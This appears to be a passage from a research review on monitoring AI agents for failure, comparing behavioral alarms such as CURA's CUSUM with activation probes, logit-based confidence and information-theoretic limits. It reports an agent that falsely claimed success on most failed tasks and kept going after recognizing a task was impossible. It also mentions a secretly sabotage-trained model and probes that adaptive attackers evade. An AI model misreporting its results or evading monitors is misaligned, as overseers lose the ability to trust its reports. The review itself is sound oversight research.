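*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) applied a unit-weighted rule to computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. The study ran an agent on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer jobs such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. The agent used Qwen3.7-plus to check whether a task was possible, make a plan and carry it out in up to 100 steps. It tried each task once, solving 290 and failing 71.

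The agent's own reports were almost useless as a warning. Of the 71 failures, 64 (90%) ended with a claim of success. The agent had a command for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls. Its instructions may partly explain this, since they reserved the command for unrecoverable errors and told the agent not to question the feasibility check. That check wrongly passed seven impossible tasks, and in four of them the agent wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible but carried on. A weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, declared failure 142 times on the same 361 tasks.

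#### Scoring a finished run

For runs that had already ended, Kumar and colleagues combined eight signals:

- total output tokens and number of steps
- how often the agent's reasoning included one of sixteen preset patterns, such as "going in circles" or "try again"
- how often the agent used such a phrase and then repeated a recent action
- how often it pressed Escape
- the average and the maximum oddness of its steps, judged by duration, tokens, length of reasoning and change on the screen, compared with similar steps in successful runs
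- the largest gap between the next screen and a forecast from a small model trained on successful runs

These are all behavioral signals, because the image model that turns the screenshots into numbers is separate from the agent. However, the score uses unequal weights, which Kumar and colleagues fitted to labeled runs with logistic regression and tested on tasks left out of the fitting.

| Signals used | AUROC |
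|---|---|
| Total tokens alone | 0.802 |
| Tokens and steps | 0.794 |
| Plus phrases, repeated actions and Escape | 0.797 |
| Plus odd steps | 0.803 |
| Plus unexpected screens (all eight) | 0.828 |
| Fourteen signals | 0.811 |

The eight signals beat the token count by 0.026, which isn't significant with 71 failures (p = 0.101). In a stricter test, Kumar and colleagues reselected the signals and refitted the models of normal behavior within each training split, and the score fell to 0.802, the same as for tokens alone. Adding six more signals from the feasibility check and the plan significantly lowered the eight-signal score. On the weaker agent's runs, the unexpected-screen signal lowered the AUROC from 0.784 for length alone to 0.768.

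The other signals have some predictive value. A version with twelve signals and no total token or step count reached 0.808, though some of those twelve partly reflect length, since the oddness of a step depends partly on how many tokens the agent wrote during it. The main problem seems to be overlap, since most of the signals predict failure on their own but add little once the total token count is included.

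#### Raising an alarm during a run

The online alarm is the unit-weighted part of CURA. At each step $t$ it takes six signals: difficulty phrases over the last ten steps, the oddness of the step, the unexpectedness of the screen, the tokens written, how widely the agent's visits are spread over different screens, and how new the current screen is. It standardizes each signal $s_j$ with a mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ from successful runs and adds them up:

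$$S_t = \sum_j \text{sign}_j \, \frac{s_{j,t} - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

Kumar and colleagues set each sign to +1 or −1 in advance, so that a larger value always meant more risk. Novelty got a minus sign, for example, because an agent that has stopped reaching new screens is probably stuck.

One strange step shouldn't set off an alarm, so the monitor accumulates the evidence with a method called CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954:

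$$W_0 = 0, \qquad W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + S_t - 0.5).$$

If the first four values of $S_t$ are 2, −1, 3 and 4, the running total is 1.5, 0, 2.5 and 6. Ordinary steps lower the total, and a sustained run of bad steps raises it until it reaches a threshold and triggers the alarm.

Choosing the threshold takes only successful runs. Kumar and colleagues fitted the models of normal behavior on some of these runs and set others aside. They then tried thresholds from high to low on the second group, testing each time whether they could rule out a false-alarm rate above the budget. They stopped at the first threshold that failed and kept the one before it. With 95% confidence, this keeps the false-alarm rate within the budget on successful runs of the same kind. The threshold was 16.97 for a 10% budget and 5.47 for a 20% budget, so the total of 6 in the example would trigger an alarm only with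 the 20% budget.

No labeled failures go into the alarm's threshold or its weights, because the designers supplied the signs themselves.

Kumar and colleagues compared the alarm with a CUSUM on tokens alone and with a rule that fires after a fixed number of steps. All three had the same false-alarm budgets.

| False-alarm budget | Failures caught by CURA | By the token alarm | By the step count |
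|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

CURA's figures come from repeated splits with separate calibration and test runs, while the two simpler alarms were scored on the same runs used to calibrate them, which gave them a slight advantage. When CURA was also scored that way at the 10% budget, it caught 30 of the 71 failures and the token alarm caught 24. CURA's alarms came a median of 31 steps before the end. The difference of six failures could be partly luck, but the gap at the 20% budget, 43 failures to 27, is more convincing.

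CURA roughly ties with the token count at the end of a run but does better during one, probably because the final token count already includes all of a long, unproductive run. Early on, every run is short, and repeated screens and phrases may reveal a stuck agent before the run's length does.

The alarm also has some practical value. Kumar and colleagues reran 70 of the failed tasks, with the model Claude Opus 5 correcting the agent whenever the 20% alarm fired. The alarm fired on 38 of them, and 23 of the 70 reruns succeeded. Letting Claude Opus 5 plan all the failed tasks from the start also produced 23 successes. Some of these tasks would probably have succeeded on a second try anyway, and Kumar and colleagues accept that ordinary variation between reruns could explain 13 of the changes in each group.

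#### What the alarm misses

CURA works best when an agent struggles for a long time. At the 10% budget, it caught 17 of the 28 failures on tasks involving several applications, but only two of nine in the browser and none of the five in the media player and the word processor. The runs it missed typically ended quickly, with little repetition and a confident but false claim of success.

In one document-editing task, the agent carried out its plan correctly, but the plan was based on wrong assumptions about style, and the result would have scored 0.29 out of 1. When given the right content, the same agent scored 0.99. Its behavior showed no irregularities that distinguished the two runs.

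The settings don't transfer well either. When a stronger model did the planning, the original monitor's AUROC dropped to 0.717 and its false-alarm rate tripled. Even if the weights have the right signs, a developer would have to recalibrate the alarm threshold after a change like this.

Kumar and colleagues didn't try activations in CURA, so the results don't show whether a probe would have caught the quiet failures that the alarm missed. They also didn't fit weights to the alarm's six signals, so it's unclear how much accuracy they lost by using preset weights.

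Kumar and colleagues also tried the agents' output probabilities. For the main agent, these predicted nothing beyond what length did. For the weaker agent, the best measure built from them had an AUROC of 0.687 at telling false claims of success from true ones, lower than several signals based on behavior alone. They also added to a set of simpler signals a 384-number summary of the agent's written reasoning, produced by a separate text model. The AUROC fell from 0.748 to 0.738, which they attributed to overfitting on only 71 failures.

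## Few labeled failures, many dimensions: bias and variance

When Kumar and colleagues added a 384-number text summary to CURA's simpler signals, the predictions got slightly worse. They attributed this to overfitting, because the data included only 71 failures. Overfitting means treating accidents of the training data as real patterns. Each extra weight adds another way to do this, so a probe with 2,048 weights starts at a disadvantage to a length monitor with three. The size of the disadvantage depends on the number of labeled cases, and in a simple setting one can calculate it exactly.

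### Noise, bias and variance

Imagine training the same kind of monitor many times, each time on a fresh sample of labeled runs, and testing every version on new runs. The average squared error is the sum of three parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Noise is the part of the outcome that the monitor's signals can't predict, however much data there is, such as a website going down near the end of a run. Bias is the error that remains after averaging the forecasts of all the versions, often because the formula is too simple for the real pattern. Variance is how far the versions' forecasts scatter around their average because each version was trained on different runs.

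Internal access can reduce the noise, if activations contain information about failure that the outside signals lack. But it also raises the variance, because there are more weights to fit. (Equal weights are the opposite extreme, with almost no variance.)

For ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear formula, this trade-off has an exact form when the predictors follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give the result and credit Breiman and Freedman with the main case in 1983. Let $n$ be the number of labeled cases, $d$ the number of predictors and $\sigma^2$ the residual variance, which is what the predictors would leave unexplained even with perfect weights. If the predictors are standardized and uncorrelated, each fitted weight misses its true value by a random amount with variance $\sigma^2/(n-d-1)$.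 On a new case the errors in all $d$ weights add up, so

$$\text{expected test error} = \sigma^2 + \frac{d\,\sigma^2}{n-d-1} = \sigma^2\,\frac{n-1}{n-d-1}.$$

With 100 cases and five predictors, the fraction is 99/94, so fitting adds about 5% to the error. With 50 predictors, it is 99/49, which roughly doubles the error. Bias is zero in this setting because the true relationship is linear and the effect of any omitted signal counts as noise. The formula also holds for correlated predictors, because replacing them with an equal number of uncorrelated linear combinations doesn't change the least-squares forecasts.

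### A worked break-even

Suppose five behavioral features explain 30% of the variance in an outcome and 50 internal features explain 40%. The residual variances are 0.70 and 0.60, and the two monitors have the same expected error when

$$\frac{0.70}{n-6} = \frac{0.60}{n-51}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = 321.$$

With fewer than 321 labeled cases, the behavioral monitor has the lower error, even though its signals are worse. If the internal monitor needs all 2,048 activation values to explain the same 40%, the break-even point rises to about 14,300 cases. In the table, forecasting the average for every case gives an error of 1.

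| Labeled cases | 5 behavioral features | 50 internal features | 2,048 internal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.74 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| 321 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 1.38 |
| 5,000 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 1.02 |
| 14,307 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 50,000 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The last column behaves oddly because with fewer cases than features, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. The figures there use the smallest such weights, following Belkin and colleagues. The error becomes infinite when the number of cases is close to 2,048 and falls on either side, a pattern called double descent. Having more features than cases can still work well if the features explain enough of the variance. In one of Belkin and colleagues' examples, 100 features explain 96% of the variance, and fitting all of them to 40 cases gives a lower error than fitting any smaller random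 subset. But their formula implies that such a fit can beat forecasting the average only if the features explain more than half of the variance, so features that explain 40% aren't enough.

The break-even is also sensitive to the size of the internal advantage. If the 50 internal features explain 35% instead of 40%, the break-even rises from 321 cases to 636.

### Why raw dimension overstates the handicap

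Real probes rarely use plain least squares. Most add a ridge (L2) penalty, so training minimizes the prediction error plus a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty pulls every weight toward zero, which adds some bias but reduces the variance. With the best choice of $\lambda$, the double-descent peak disappears.

A penalty helps only modestly if the 2,048 features are independent and equally variable. The large-sample formula for the best ridge penalty lowers the break-even in the example from about 14,300 cases to about 10,800. The larger saving comes from correlations among activation values, which tend to concentrate their variation in relatively few directions. With $v_i$ as the variance along the $i$-th independent direction and $\lambda$ measured per case, ridge regression behaves roughly as if it had

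$$d_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{v_i}{v_i+\lambda}$$

features, a number called the effective dimension. Suppose 50 directions have a variance of 1, the other 1,998 have a variance of 0.001, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The effective dimension is then about 65. Putting 65 into the break-even formula gives roughly 430 cases, though this is only an approximation.

The penalty's benefit depends on the information about failure lying in the 50 large directions. It removes 99% of the weight along each small direction, so the probe will probably miss a rare type of failure that shows up only in the small directions.

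Pretraining also helps. A language model has already learned many distinctions from its training text, and if one of them tracks failure, the probe needs labeled cases only to locate it. This may be why probes do much better than we would expect from the number of dimensions alone. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used one 2,560-number vector for each of 444 programming tasks, taken before the model wrote anything. On held-out tasks, a linear probe predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass, with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length, a weak behavioral baseline, scored 0.657.

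In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), 90 labeled examples gave an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89 on six models, and 900 examples gave 0.89 to 0.96. Results barely changed as the ridge penalty varied from 10 to 10,000, and the strong penalty of 10,000 was close to the best for every model. We would expect this if most of the useful signal lay in a few high-variance directions.

Bakker and Louizos reduced the number of features directly by replacing each activation vector with its angular distances to 300 or 600 reference examples, called anchors. These distances predicted about as well as the original 2,048 to 4,096 values. They scored 0.95 against 0.97 and 0.88 against 0.89 on the two safety datasets, and 0.82 against 0.78 on mathematics. The anchor distances used all layers while the ordinary probe used only one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dimension.

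### Why the number of failures is the limit

The simplest probe takes the average activation vector of the failures, subtracts the average of the successes, and scores new runs along that direction. For one activation value with variance $s^2$ in each group, the estimated difference between the averages has a variance of

$$s^2\left(\frac{1}{\text{failures}}+\frac{1}{\text{successes}}\right).$$

With ten failures and ten successes, the variance is $0.2s^2$. Raising the successes to 1,000 roughly halves it to $0.101s^2$, but even a million successes would leave it just above $0.1s^2$. Adding ten more failures to the 1,000 successes would reduce it to $0.051s^2$. But an agent that fails 1% of the time needs about 10,000 runs to produce 100 failures.

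Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found this pattern in two tasks, detecting spam and dishonest answers. With only 1 to 10 examples of the rare class, using all the common-class examples (1,750 ordinary emails or 340 honest answers) raised AUROC by about 0.05 compared with a balanced training set. With 50 to 150 rare examples, the gain was at most 0.007. They also had GPT-4o-mini write imitations of the rare spam emails. Using these imitations to double the number of rare examples helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but using them to multiply the number by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, apparently because the probes overfitted to GPT-4o-mini's style.

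Having few failures also limits testing. By a standard approximation, a monitor with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.06 on a test set with 20 failures, whether that set has 1,000 runs or 100,000. A study with 20 failures therefore can't distinguish a probe that scores 0.80 from one that scores 0.85.

Failures also differ in kind, and a probe may need examples of each kind. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes for three targets on between 10 and 590 synthetic conversations. Probes for high-stakes situations or harmful replies typically reached half of their eventual improvement by 22 examples, while probes for whether a reply followed the user's instruction needed 164.

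The instruction probes needed more data because their examples didn't carry over from one kind of conversation to another. Within a single kind, such as unjustified refusals or answers that contradict a supplied document, 7 to 17 examples were enough for half the gain under all three targets. But when Checkervarty trained a probe on one kind of real conversation and tested it on the others, the AUROC was 0.87 for high-stakes situations and only 0.59 for instructions. Checkervarty suggests multiplying the data needed for one kind by

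$$R = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T),$$

where $K$ is the number of kinds and $T$ is the AUROC on the other kinds. For the six kinds of instruction-following, this gives about 5, close to the measured 4.7. By this reasoning, 100 failures of six unrelated kinds are worth only about 17 examples each.

These counts somewhat understate how many labels the probes used. Checkervarty used another 290 to 1,908 labeled conversations to decide when to stop training, which someone with only 80 labels wouldn't have.

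When failures are scarce, one can train the probe to predict something plentiful that correlates with failure. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, wanted to predict whether a model's correct answer to a competition problem would survive changes to the problem, but they had only 34 labeled cases from the small models they could probe. So they trained probes on 497 other problems to predict how long a model would reason, which requires no failure labels. The probe's estimate separated robust from fragile answers with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.53 for problem length. However, the probe's 95% interval ran from 0.71 to 1.00, and they had used the same 34 cases to decide whether long reasoning indicated a robust or a fragile answer. On a second set of problems, the relationship reversed and the AUROC fell to 0.35. A substitute label reduces variance,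 but it can introduce a large bias if its link to failure changes.

### QueRE: about 50 questions instead of thousands of activations

QueRE, Sam and colleagues' method of asking a model follow-up questions, looks like a good example of why having few features helps. A linear classifier combines its main inputs, which are the roughly 50 probabilities of "yes". They wrote a few of the questions about confidence themselves and had GPT-4 generate another 40. They also added the model's confidence before and after they showed it its own answer and, for tasks with a fixed set of answers, the probability of each option.

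They compared QueRE with linear classifiers on two richer inputs, the activation vector at the last token and the full logits (the model's scores for every token in its vocabulary). The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3 70B when the training and test questions came from the same benchmark.

| Benchmark | Last-token activations | Full logits | Confidence after answering | QueRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
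| Natural Questions | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| SQuAD | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| BoolQ | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| WinoGrande | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| HaluEval | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| DHate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.79 |

Across all seven benchmarks and three sizes of Llama 3, QueRE beat the activations in 12 of 21 comparisons. Its large wins were on Natural Questions and SQuAD, where the model writes an open-ended answer. Activations won clearly on DHate, which tests whether a model can recognize hateful posts, and on CommonsenseQA with the two smaller models.

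QueRE's lead over simpler behavioral signals also depended on the model. On Natural Questions, QueRE scored 0.68 for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. The single question about confidence after answering scored 0.67 and 0.68, respectively, so QueRE's other questions added almost nothing.

QueRE classifiers transferred between benchmarks much better than activation probes did. When trained on SQuAD and tested on Natural Questions, the QueRE classifier scored 0.90, while the activation probe scored 0.49, no better than chance. When trained on Natural Questions and tested on SQuAD, they scored 0.79 and 0.50.

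But the single after-answer confidence score reached 0.80 and 0.78 on the same two tests. It has no fitted weights, so changing the training data can't affect it. On SQuAD, QueRE beat this score by 0.11 when trained on SQuAD but by only 0.01 when trained on Natural Questions, so a single question provided most of the predictive performance that QueRE kept after the change of benchmark.

#### The guarantees and their assumption

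Sam and colleagues also calculated a guaranteed minimum accuracy for each classifier on new cases. With 99% probability ($\delta = 0.01$), a classifier's error rate exceeds its error rate on the training data by no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2/(4s_0^2) + \ln(n/\delta) + 10}{n-1}},$$

where $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights and $s_0^2$ is a variance chosen in advance for how large the weights are likely to be. Even with weights close to zero, 1,000 training cases leave a margin of about 15 percentage points.

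On SQuAD with Llama 3 8B, the guaranteed accuracy was 81% for QueRE and 57% for activations. With the 70B model, it was 76% for QueRE and 45% for activations. On DHate, the activations had the better guarantee. The formula includes the size of the weights but not their number, so having fewer features doesn't by itself explain QueRE's better guarantee on SQuAD.

The guarantee assumes that the language model's representations are independent of the benchmark data, which can fail if the model saw the benchmark during its own training. Sam and colleagues suggest testing for contamination or using datasets released after the model's training. SQuAD dates from 2016 and Natural Questions from 2019, both well before Llama 3, so the assumption is doubtful for them. The guarantee also covers only new cases from the same source as the training data, so it can't explain the transfer results.

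#### Does low dimension explain the result?

The activation baseline, a single linear probe on one token's vector, may have been weak. When Sam and colleagues replaced the linear classifiers with small neural networks, QueRE kept most of its leads. But on CommonsenseQA, the network using the 70B model's activations scored 0.50, while the linear probe had scored 0.95. The network evidently failed to train, so this wasn't a fair test of stronger probes.

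More recent studies find that a model's outputs often outperform its activations on knowledge questions. According to *Detection Without Correction* (2026), output confidence detected false answers better than probes did in every tested model with more than 410 million parameters. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on three knowledge benchmarks, using a direction estimated from 50 labeled questions. The direction matched a logistic-regression probe but had a lower AUROC than the model's own output in every model.

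Too little data doesn't seem to be the main reason the direction trails the output. When Armstrong and colleagues used 200 labeled questions, the direction was still 8 to 13 points behind. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the direction beat the output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41 points, so the size of the vector didn't prevent it from working.

### When the data change

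Variance is the error from having too few cases, and more cases of the same kind reduce it. Distribution shift is a different problem, because even perfectly estimated weights can be wrong for new data. If hard problems in the training set tend to involve geometry, a probe may give weight to geometry and then fail on a set where the hard problems involve probability.

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) measured this with two models that wrote programs and then gave a yes-or-no verdict on their own work. One set of monitors predicted whether the program was correct, and another predicted whether the model's verdict was right. They trained the monitors on one programming language and tested them on Python, C++ and Java. The table gives average AUROCs.

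| Target and monitor | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program: model's confidence | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Program: probe | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Verdict: model's confidence | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Verdict: probe | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Verdict: six learned directions | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

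The probes scored 0.09 to 0.17 lower in a new language, while confidence scored about the same. In predicting whether the program was correct, the probe's remaining lead over confidence was no longer significant for either model. Changing the benchmark hurt the verdict monitors more than changing the language. After training on competition-style problems, the Qwen probe fell from 0.70 to 0.48 on practical tasks that use software libraries, below the 0.55 for confidence.

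The last row shows whether using fewer dimensions helps a probe transfer. Campos and colleagues looked for six directions that control the verdict. They copied the activation values along those directions from one program's evaluation into another's, and adjusted the directions until the second evaluation usually gave the first program's verdict. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe on the six directions scored 0.70 to 0.75 in new languages, while probes on six random directions scored 0.48 to 0.61, no better than the full vector's 0.67. So using fewer dimensions didn't help by itself. On gpt-oss, Campos and colleagues found no significant advantage for the learned directions, and the best way to choose directions remains unclear.

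How well QueRE transfers may therefore depend more on what its features mean than on how many there are. The question "Do you think your answer is correct?" means the same thing on every benchmark, whereas a direction in activation space that happens to separate right from wrong answers on SQuAD may mean something else on other questions.

Some probes do keep their advantage without retraining when the inputs change. In *Legible Failures* (2026), probes detected when a model mixed up which obligation belonged to which party in its prompt. They still beat the model's own confidence by an average of 0.10 when the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference changed. They beat it for all six models under each change, and for five of the six when two changes were combined. These were fairly narrow changes to a single artificial task, much milder than a switch from contest problems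 to library code.

Changes in input length can also hurt probes that average scores across tokens. Suppose ten tokens in a prompt each score 5 and all the others score 0. The average is 0.5 if the prompt has 100 tokens but only 0.005 if it has 10,000. Kramár and colleagues found that existing probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and that training on long prompts raised training costs more than tenfold. One of their new designs adds up the highest token score from each of several learned scoring rules, so harmless text can't dilute the signal. With that and similar designs, their best probes detected cyber misuse about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro used as text monitors, which are much more expensive. The probes still needed diverse training data and remained vulnerable to attackers who adapted to them. The training data problem is harder for deception probes, since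 researchers usually have to train them on staged examples.

Developers also change the model itself. According to *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), old probes mostly still work when the weights are stored at lower precision, but fine-tuning often makes them unreliable. The activations usually still contain the signal, but the probe's direction no longer lines up with it. Developers won't notice this unless they test the probe again. Realigning the activations sometimes repairs the probe without new labels.

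Bakker and Louizos's anchors offer a way to transfer a probe to an entirely different model. Each model processes the same anchor examples, so distances to the anchors are comparable across models even when the activations aren't. On average, transferred probes kept at least 85% of their AUROC above chance. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, AUROC was 0.96 both before and after the transfer, but on TruthfulQA it fell from 0.89 to about 0.73. Bakker and Louizos found that transfer could fail even when a probe trained on the new model would have worked well. A developer would therefore still need some labeled failures from the new model to know whether the old monitor can be trusted.

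## How much internal signals repeat what the transcript already shows

Even with unlimited labeled failures, a probe can beat a behavioral monitor only if it extracts information from the activations that the monitor can't extract from the transcript. Activations depend only on the weights and the text so far, so anyone with both can reproduce them by running the text through the model again. But most behavioral monitors lack the weights, and all have limited computing power, so internal access can still help.

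### The data-processing inequality

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If half of all runs fail, someone who knows nothing else about a run has 1 bit of uncertainty about its outcome. Suppose the transcript separates the runs into two equal groups, one in which 10% fail and one in which 90% fail. About 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the transcript carries about 0.53 bits of information about failure. This reduction in uncertainty is the mutual information $I(X;Y)$ between the observation $X$, here the transcript, and the outcome $Y$.

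According to the data-processing inequality, no calculation on the observation can increase this amount. For any function $g$,

$$I(g(X);Y) \le I(X;Y),$$

because anyone who has $X$ can compute $g(X)$ and then make any forecast that $g(X)$ allows. With known weights, the activations are a function of the transcript, so they can't carry more information about failure than the transcript does. The full set of activations doesn't carry less either, as Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, points out, because the first layer gives each token a vector from which one can recover the token. But a probe often gets a single vector from one layer, which may have lost some of the detail in the text.

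An observer who doesn't know the weights may learn something from the activations that the transcript doesn't show, because activations depend on the weights as well as the text. Suppose a company runs one of two versions of a model, one of which was secretly trained to sabotage certain projects. If both would write the same text on today's task, the transcript can't show which version is running, but the activations might.

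Limited computing power also restricts what an observer can learn from data. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In theory, the messages carry a lot of information about the opponent's plans, since unlimited computation could break the code, but an analyst learns almost nothing from them until someone decrypts them.

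### Usable information

To define usable information, Xu and colleagues first fix the set $\mathcal{V}$ of forecasting rules that an observer can use, such as all linear rules. For each rule $f$, they average $-\log_2$ of the probability that the rule gave to the actual outcome. The best average in the set measures the remaining uncertainty:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f(Y \mid X)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

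Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains when the rules get no observation. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller set, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, because a calculation can put information into a form that the allowed rules can use.

For example, suppose a coding agent should change both a function and the code that calls it, or neither. A run fails if the agent changes only one, and all four combinations are equally common. The transcript shows which edits the agent made, so it contains the full 1 bit of information about failure. But a linear rule with one weight per edit can't use any of it, because each edit is as common in successful runs as in failed ones. The best such rule predicts a 50% chance of failure for every run. If a layer of the model computes a value that is 1 when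 the agent makes only one edit and 0 otherwise, a linear probe on that value recovers the full bit.

An internal signal adds no information to the transcript, but it makes the information already there easier to use. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes a similar point about embeddings, the vectors that represent words, which are easier to learn from than raw word sequences. This ease of use is probably the main reason a linear probe can outperform a simple text monitor on failures that are visible in the text. But a second language model that reads the transcript also does a lot of computation and may recover the same information, so the probe's advantage depends on which text monitor it is compared with.

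### Measuring what a signal adds

Subtracting one monitor's score from another's doesn't show how much of their information overlaps. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in research on grammar. Researchers would train one probe on a model's activations and another on a baseline, such as a vector for the word without its context, and compare how accurately the probes named parts of speech. Activations that encoded the part of speech only for ambiguous words, such as "run", would score lower than the baseline because most words aren't ambiguous, even though they would supply the information the baseline lacked.

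Hewitt and colleagues instead train one probe on the baseline and another on the baseline and the activations together. The difference between the probes' performance estimates how much usable information the activations add. For ELMo, an older language model, the usual comparison put the information about parts of speech at 0.20 bits in the first contextual layer and 0.16 in the second. The new method put it at 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent gap between the layers came from information that the word itself already supplied.

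For failure prediction, the same approach takes three monitors: one with the behavioral signals $B$, one with the internal signals $I$, and one with both. The incremental gain is

$$\text{AUROC}(B, I) - \text{AUROC}(B).$$

Suppose a length monitor and a probe each have an AUROC of 0.80, and both scores are normally distributed, with the same spread among failures as among successes. Let $r$ be the correlation between the two scores within each of those groups. The best combination then has an AUROC of

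$$\Phi\left(0.842\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+r}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\Phi(0.842)$ is 0.80.

| Correlation within each group | AUROC of the combination | Incremental gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.883 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.834 | 0.034 |
| 0.9 | 0.806 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0 |

A weak signal can even add more than a strong one. A probe with an AUROC of 0.60 would raise the combined AUROC to 0.92 if it correlated with length at 0.9 within each group, because it would act as a suppressor variable for length.

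In theory, adding an internal signal to a behavioral monitor can't make it worse, because the combined monitor can give the signal a weight of zero. In practice, measured gains are sometimes negative because of estimation error. Denamganaï describes work by Parrack and colleagues that compared the same deception monitor with and without a probe's scores. The scores helped only a little, and they made the monitor worse on the one dataset where the visible text was enough to tell whether a statement was true.

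### A ceiling, and a question the transcript doesn't settle

Denamganaï studied natural language autoencoders, which pair two models. One writes an English description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. If the transcript settles a question, such as whether a user asked about trademarks or copyright, the inequality puts the three kinds of evidence in order:

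$$I(Y;\text{description}) \le I(Y;\text{activation}) \le I(Y;\text{transcript}) = H(Y).$$

The last term, $H(Y)$, is the total uncertainty about the answer. A monitor that uses only the activation or its description therefore cannot outperform a good enough reader of the transcript.

The results followed this ordering. Each monitor had to pick the true account of a conversation from a set that included up to eight false versions, each with one or two altered claims. Wording alone sometimes gave the false versions away, so Denamganaï also scored each monitor with evidence from the wrong conversation and measured how much of the gap between that score and a perfect one the monitor closed with the right evidence. On 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, a language model that read the transcript closed 99.7% of the gap, and a much smaller text model closed 63%. A linear probe closed 17%, and a language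 model that read the descriptions closed 12%. When a paraphrase replaced the true account, the probe's share fell to 5%, which wasn't distinguishable from zero.

The comparison somewhat favored the transcript reader, because the filter kept only false versions that another model had rejected after reading the transcript. The probe was also trained to predict a summary vector for the whole conversation rather than to check claims. But the result shows how much detail a single activation can lose, or at least hold in a form that a linear probe can't recover.

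A second experiment tested whether a hint caused a model's answer, which the transcript doesn't show. Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no written reasoning. The prompts contained one of four hints, such as a professor's opinion or grading code that revealed an answer. In one example, the model answered B without a hint and switched to D when the professor recommended D. In the matching control, the professor recommended B and the model stayed with B. In both transcripts, the model gives the letter named in the hint, but the hint changed the answer only in the first.

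A linear probe on the activation just before the answer separated hints that changed Qwen's answer from control hints with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.72 on two sets of questions. On a second model, Gemma-3-12B, the scores were 0.87 and 0.76. These figures are less convincing than they look because the hints that changed Qwen's answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the control hints usually pointed to the right one. Someone who knew the correct answers but nothing about the model could score 0.82 on the first set by guessing that every wrong hint changed the answer.

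Denamganaï therefore also looked only at questions that Qwen got wrong without a hint, where this shortcut scores 0.5. The probe reached 0.84 on those in the first set, with a wide interval from 0.67 to 0.96. That is 68% of the way from chance to a perfect score. A language model reading the transcript got 21% of the way on such questions across both sets, and that result wasn't significant. The probe's position in the text was the best of nine that Denamganaï compared on Qwen, which may inflate the Qwen results. But the study used the same position for Gemma without choosing again.

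The probe shows that Qwen's activations contained information about what caused the answer. A transcript reader mostly couldn't get this information, and none of the 465 English descriptions of the activations mentioned a hint.

However, the correct labels came from asking the model the same question without the hint, which anyone with ordinary access can do. So a behavioral monitor that can send one more query doesn't need the activations here, if it knows which part of the prompt to remove. How well a behavioral monitor can perform in practice depends on whether it can only read the transcript or can also question the model.

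### A probe against eleven features of the text

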